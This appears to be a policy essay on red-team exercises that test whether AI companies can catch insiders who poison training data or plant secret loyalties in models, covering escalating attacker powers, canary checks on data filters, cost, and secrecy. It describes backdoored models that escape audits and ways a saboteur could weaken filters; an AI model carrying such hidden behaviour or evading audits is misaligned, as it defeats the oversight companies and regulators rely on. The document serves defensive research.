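Forethought proposes a contest in which the red team gradually gains the powers of a strong insider. The red team wins if it trains a model that escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. The procedure has four main steps:

1. The blue team adopts the best available data filters and audits, and then stops changing them.
2. The red team tries to poison the training data. If it fails, it gains further powers, such as adding large amounts of data at any stage, practising against the blue team's methods or inspecting the model partway through training.
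3. Once an attack succeeds, the red team stops changing it and the blue team improves its defences until it can catch the attack reliably.
4. If the blue team can't do so, it gains powers of its own, such as keeping its methods secret or tracking where all the data came from.

Such a contest would show which of the red team's abilities defeats the defence. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 20% as soon as the red team could practise against the tests, a company would know to restrict access to them, which it couldn't learn from a single detection rate of 60%. Forethought gives this as one reason to do the research early, since some fixes, such as tamper-proof records of training data, could take a long time to build.

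Measurement is also a useful check on expert guesses. The January 2026 note suggests that questioning a current model could probably reveal a secret loyalty. Four months later, Lamerton and Roger published audits of this kind that exposed hardly any of their models' loyalties, even though the models were small.

As with the fuzzers and their planted bugs, the procedure's weakness is that the blue team may learn to catch only one fixed attack. Forethought says the ideal result is a defence that also works on new attacks. To check this, the organiser would need to hold back some attacks, as the TrojAI programme did with its test data.

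The proposal would also need changes before it could test the review of a generator, because it concentrates on poisoned training data and audits of the trained model. Its two main scenarios assume that a company can already stop people from swapping the weights or prompt of a widely deployed model. Forethought suspects that AI companies don't yet prevent such swaps reliably and depend on audits of the trained model alone.

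### Attacks led by the government

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise test attacks on AI companies. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the companies' systems, while private security firms would start with some access and try to corrupt a model. The work is split this way because few people are good at both. The security firms' task is closer to an insider's, since an insider doesn't need to break in.

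The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for AI developers that have large federal contracts or are designated as critical infrastructure. The private firms acting as attackers would start with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then lose these advantages round by round, which is the reverse of Forethought's order. Starting with the strongest attacker quickly shows whether the defence can withstand a capable insider, while starting with a weak one lets the blue team fix simple problems first. The order could affect the scores, because reviewers learn from every round.

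Outside attackers have a clear advantage when the suspected insider might be a manager, because an executive who can influence an internal review can presumably influence an internal exercise too. Government agencies also have long experience with spies, which most AI companies lack. TrojAI provides some precedent, although its test teams planted backdoors in models made for the purpose and not inside a company. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test AI models before critical use.

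Banerjee and Aarne also suggest a much smaller test that a company could run all the time. Staff would plant known malicious examples in the data and check that the filters remove them. If the examples get through, somebody may have tampered with the filters. The company should vary the examples, because an insider who knows them could weaken a filter against all other malicious data and it would still pass the test.

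### Cost, danger and lessons for saboteurs

Realistic attacks take far more work to prepare than to review. In the Redwood study, one researcher carried out ten research projects, each chosen to take less than two weeks, and produced 22 honest or sabotaged versions of them. The 104 human audits took at most 156 hours of active work in total. Editing a generator should take much less time than a whole research project, but a red team that practises against the tests and waits for a suitable change would still need weeks or months.

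Attacking a real training run could permanently corrupt a model and waste millions of dollars of computing, so Banerjee and Aarne would use separate equipment and copies of the training pipeline. They admit that this is less realistic and aren't sure it would be realistic enough. A copy also lacks some opportunities that a real insider has, such as a rushed launch or a colleague who approves changes without reading them. They don't know how a red team could realistically test attacks on the earliest stage of training, because later stages may remove the planted behaviour.

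The hardest objection to answer is that a successful exercise teaches people how to commit sabotage. If the red team consists of employees, several of them will have learned a method that works and that their colleagues failed to detect. Delaney and colleagues warn that even a description of a company's defences against insiders could guide an attacker, and recommend giving it to regulators in a confidential annex. Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results of their exercises and sharing anonymised lessons among the participating companies.

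Secrecy also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing knowledge of the data filters among separate teams slows the work and could make the filters worse. It also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system, any of whom could be the insider. A reasonable compromise would be to hire outsiders for the red team, fix each weakness before telling other staff about it, and publish the detection and false-alarm rates without the mechanisms. The rates are of little help to a saboteur, but regulators and customers could use them to judge whether the defence works.

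### What AI companies have said

Anthropic ran a blind exercise on an altered model, the hidden-objective game, and published the results. The model was made for research, and the exercise did not involve a change to a working data generator.

Other public statements are less specific. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Indian Express that the company invests heavily in protection against attacks, including those by insiders. One person familiar with the matter said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. Mint describes training sessions in which OpenAI staff learn how spies might approach them, such as a friendly stranger at a playground who asks about their work. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. These measures are mainly meant to protect secrets, and a company could do all of them well without knowing whether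 its reviewers would notice a bad line in a generator's prompt.

A company that runs planted-edit exercises might have good reason not to disclose them. If it followed the advice of Delaney and colleagues, it would report the results to regulators in the confidential annex, and the public would not see them.
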